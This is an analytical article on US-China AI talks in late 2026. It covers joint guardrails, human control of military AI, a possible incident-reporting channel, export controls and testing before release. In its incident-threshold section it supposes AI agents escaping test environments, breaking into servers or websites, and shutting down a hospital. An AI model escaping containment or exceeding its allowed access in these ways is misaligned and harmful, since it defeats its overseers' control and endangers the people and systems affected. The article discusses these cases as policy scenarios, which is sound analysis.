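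Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, with AI, trade, Taiwan and chips on the agenda. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The US government had not published its own account when NDTV published *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

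Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the next day. This was a notable change, since he has usually argued that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. Trump may have been more receptive because growing technology outages in the United States had recently led him to replace the White House cyber director.

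On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue in Caixin as scheduled for November. The governments met their deadline if the technical conversations or the summit counted as the promised exchange, but neither had announced a separate meeting of the dialogue by then. They had also published no alert threshold, joint test or timetable.

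### Human control of military AI

In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent reported the most specific outcome of the talks. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. It also notes that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is much broader, so China would probably have mentioned it if Chinese officials understood it the same way.

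It is also unclear what would break the agreement. For example, it might or might not allow an officer to approve a mission and then let drones choose and attack 50 targets without further human approval. If an officer had to approve every strike, ten seconds for each might or might not be enough to comply. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Neither government has explained how it would apply the agreement or check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

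The safety institutions can contribute little on military AI for now. CnAISDA's founders concentrate on civilian AI, and the World Internet Conference report excludes military uses, so the governments cannot simply adopt a definition from either.

### What an incident channel would need

Paul Triolo, who doubted that Shanghai AI Laboratory could act as an independent tester, told VOA that the incident channel would first require each government to have a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for telling each other, and technical staff who can understand the reports. He suggested that these staff could work through existing safety institutes or new regulators.

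European law already requires providers of the riskiest models to report incidents. The United States has no such requirement at the federal level, and in December Gong Ke was still calling for one in China. If a company doesn't disclose an incident, its government can't warn other countries about it.

Experts quoted by VOA also disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks and says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

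These thresholds give different answers in realistic cases:

- *An American agent shuts down a hospital in Shanghai.* Everyone would want an immediate warning, though the Americans might not know about it first.
- *An agent escapes from a test and enters a company's servers, but does no lasting damage.* Triolo's trigger is met if the servers are in either country. Chan's probably is not. Yet this is the sort of warning that might help the other side prevent something worse.
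- *Criminals in a third country use an altered Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank.* The developer may know nothing about it, and nobody in the Chinese government may know either. It is also unclear whether this counts as a Chinese incident just because the model came from China.

A warning detailed enough to be useful may also reveal a weakness. If the United States told China how an agent got out of its test environment, Chinese developers could check their own environments, but Chinese intelligence could also learn how to attack American ones. Triolo says how long the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Even a short warning that gave the time, the systems affected and advice on stopping the attack would be useful.

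In China, CnAISDA has no known staff on call around the clock to receive such a warning. CNCERT, which already coordinates responses to cyberattacks, looks better suited. CnAISDA's members could help beforehand by agreeing with foreign institutes on what counts as a "serious" loss of control.

### Principle and interest

One way to separate principles from interests is to ask whether each government would keep its present view if China had the best chips and the United States wanted to buy them.

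China and the United States probably won't agree on export controls, and each seems to consider the other's restrictions unfair but not its own. The United States tightened its rules again on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. China objected, but it had itself banned exports of certain critical minerals to the United States, a ban it has since suspended, and in October it proposed controls on some AI technologies.

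The dispute over who leads also mostly reflects each country's interests. On 20 November Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", using SI to mean super intelligence. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, thinks Trump wants the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui's view as analysis, not as a complaint, and it matches what Trump and Bessent have said. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators gave an explanation flattering to China, saying that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

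On political content, by contrast, the Party would still want Chinese models to avoid criticising it even if they dominated the world market, and American officials would still object. The Party would probably also still insist on its own authority over AI.

China's and the United States' preferences about where global AI rules should be made reflect both long-held principles and current interests. China's support for the UN fits its long-standing emphasis on sovereign equality, but it might favor small groups more if it led the G7. American opposition to international regulation is older than Trump's AI policy, but it would be harder to maintain if other countries controlled the leading AI companies and Americans had no say in how those companies behaved.

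How soon people might lose control of AI is a question of fact, not of principle or interest, so better evidence could change people's minds. CNA reported in September that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable. If joint tests showed otherwise, a government could change its policy without giving up a principle, although a government that was behind in AI might not want to believe the results.

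This makes testing before release a more promising subject for the next talks than chips or political content. Abiri argues that an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's list for Shenzhen included the same subject. Neither country's national law requires developers to test for catastrophic risks before release, so American and Chinese officials could start by comparing what their companies do voluntarily. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
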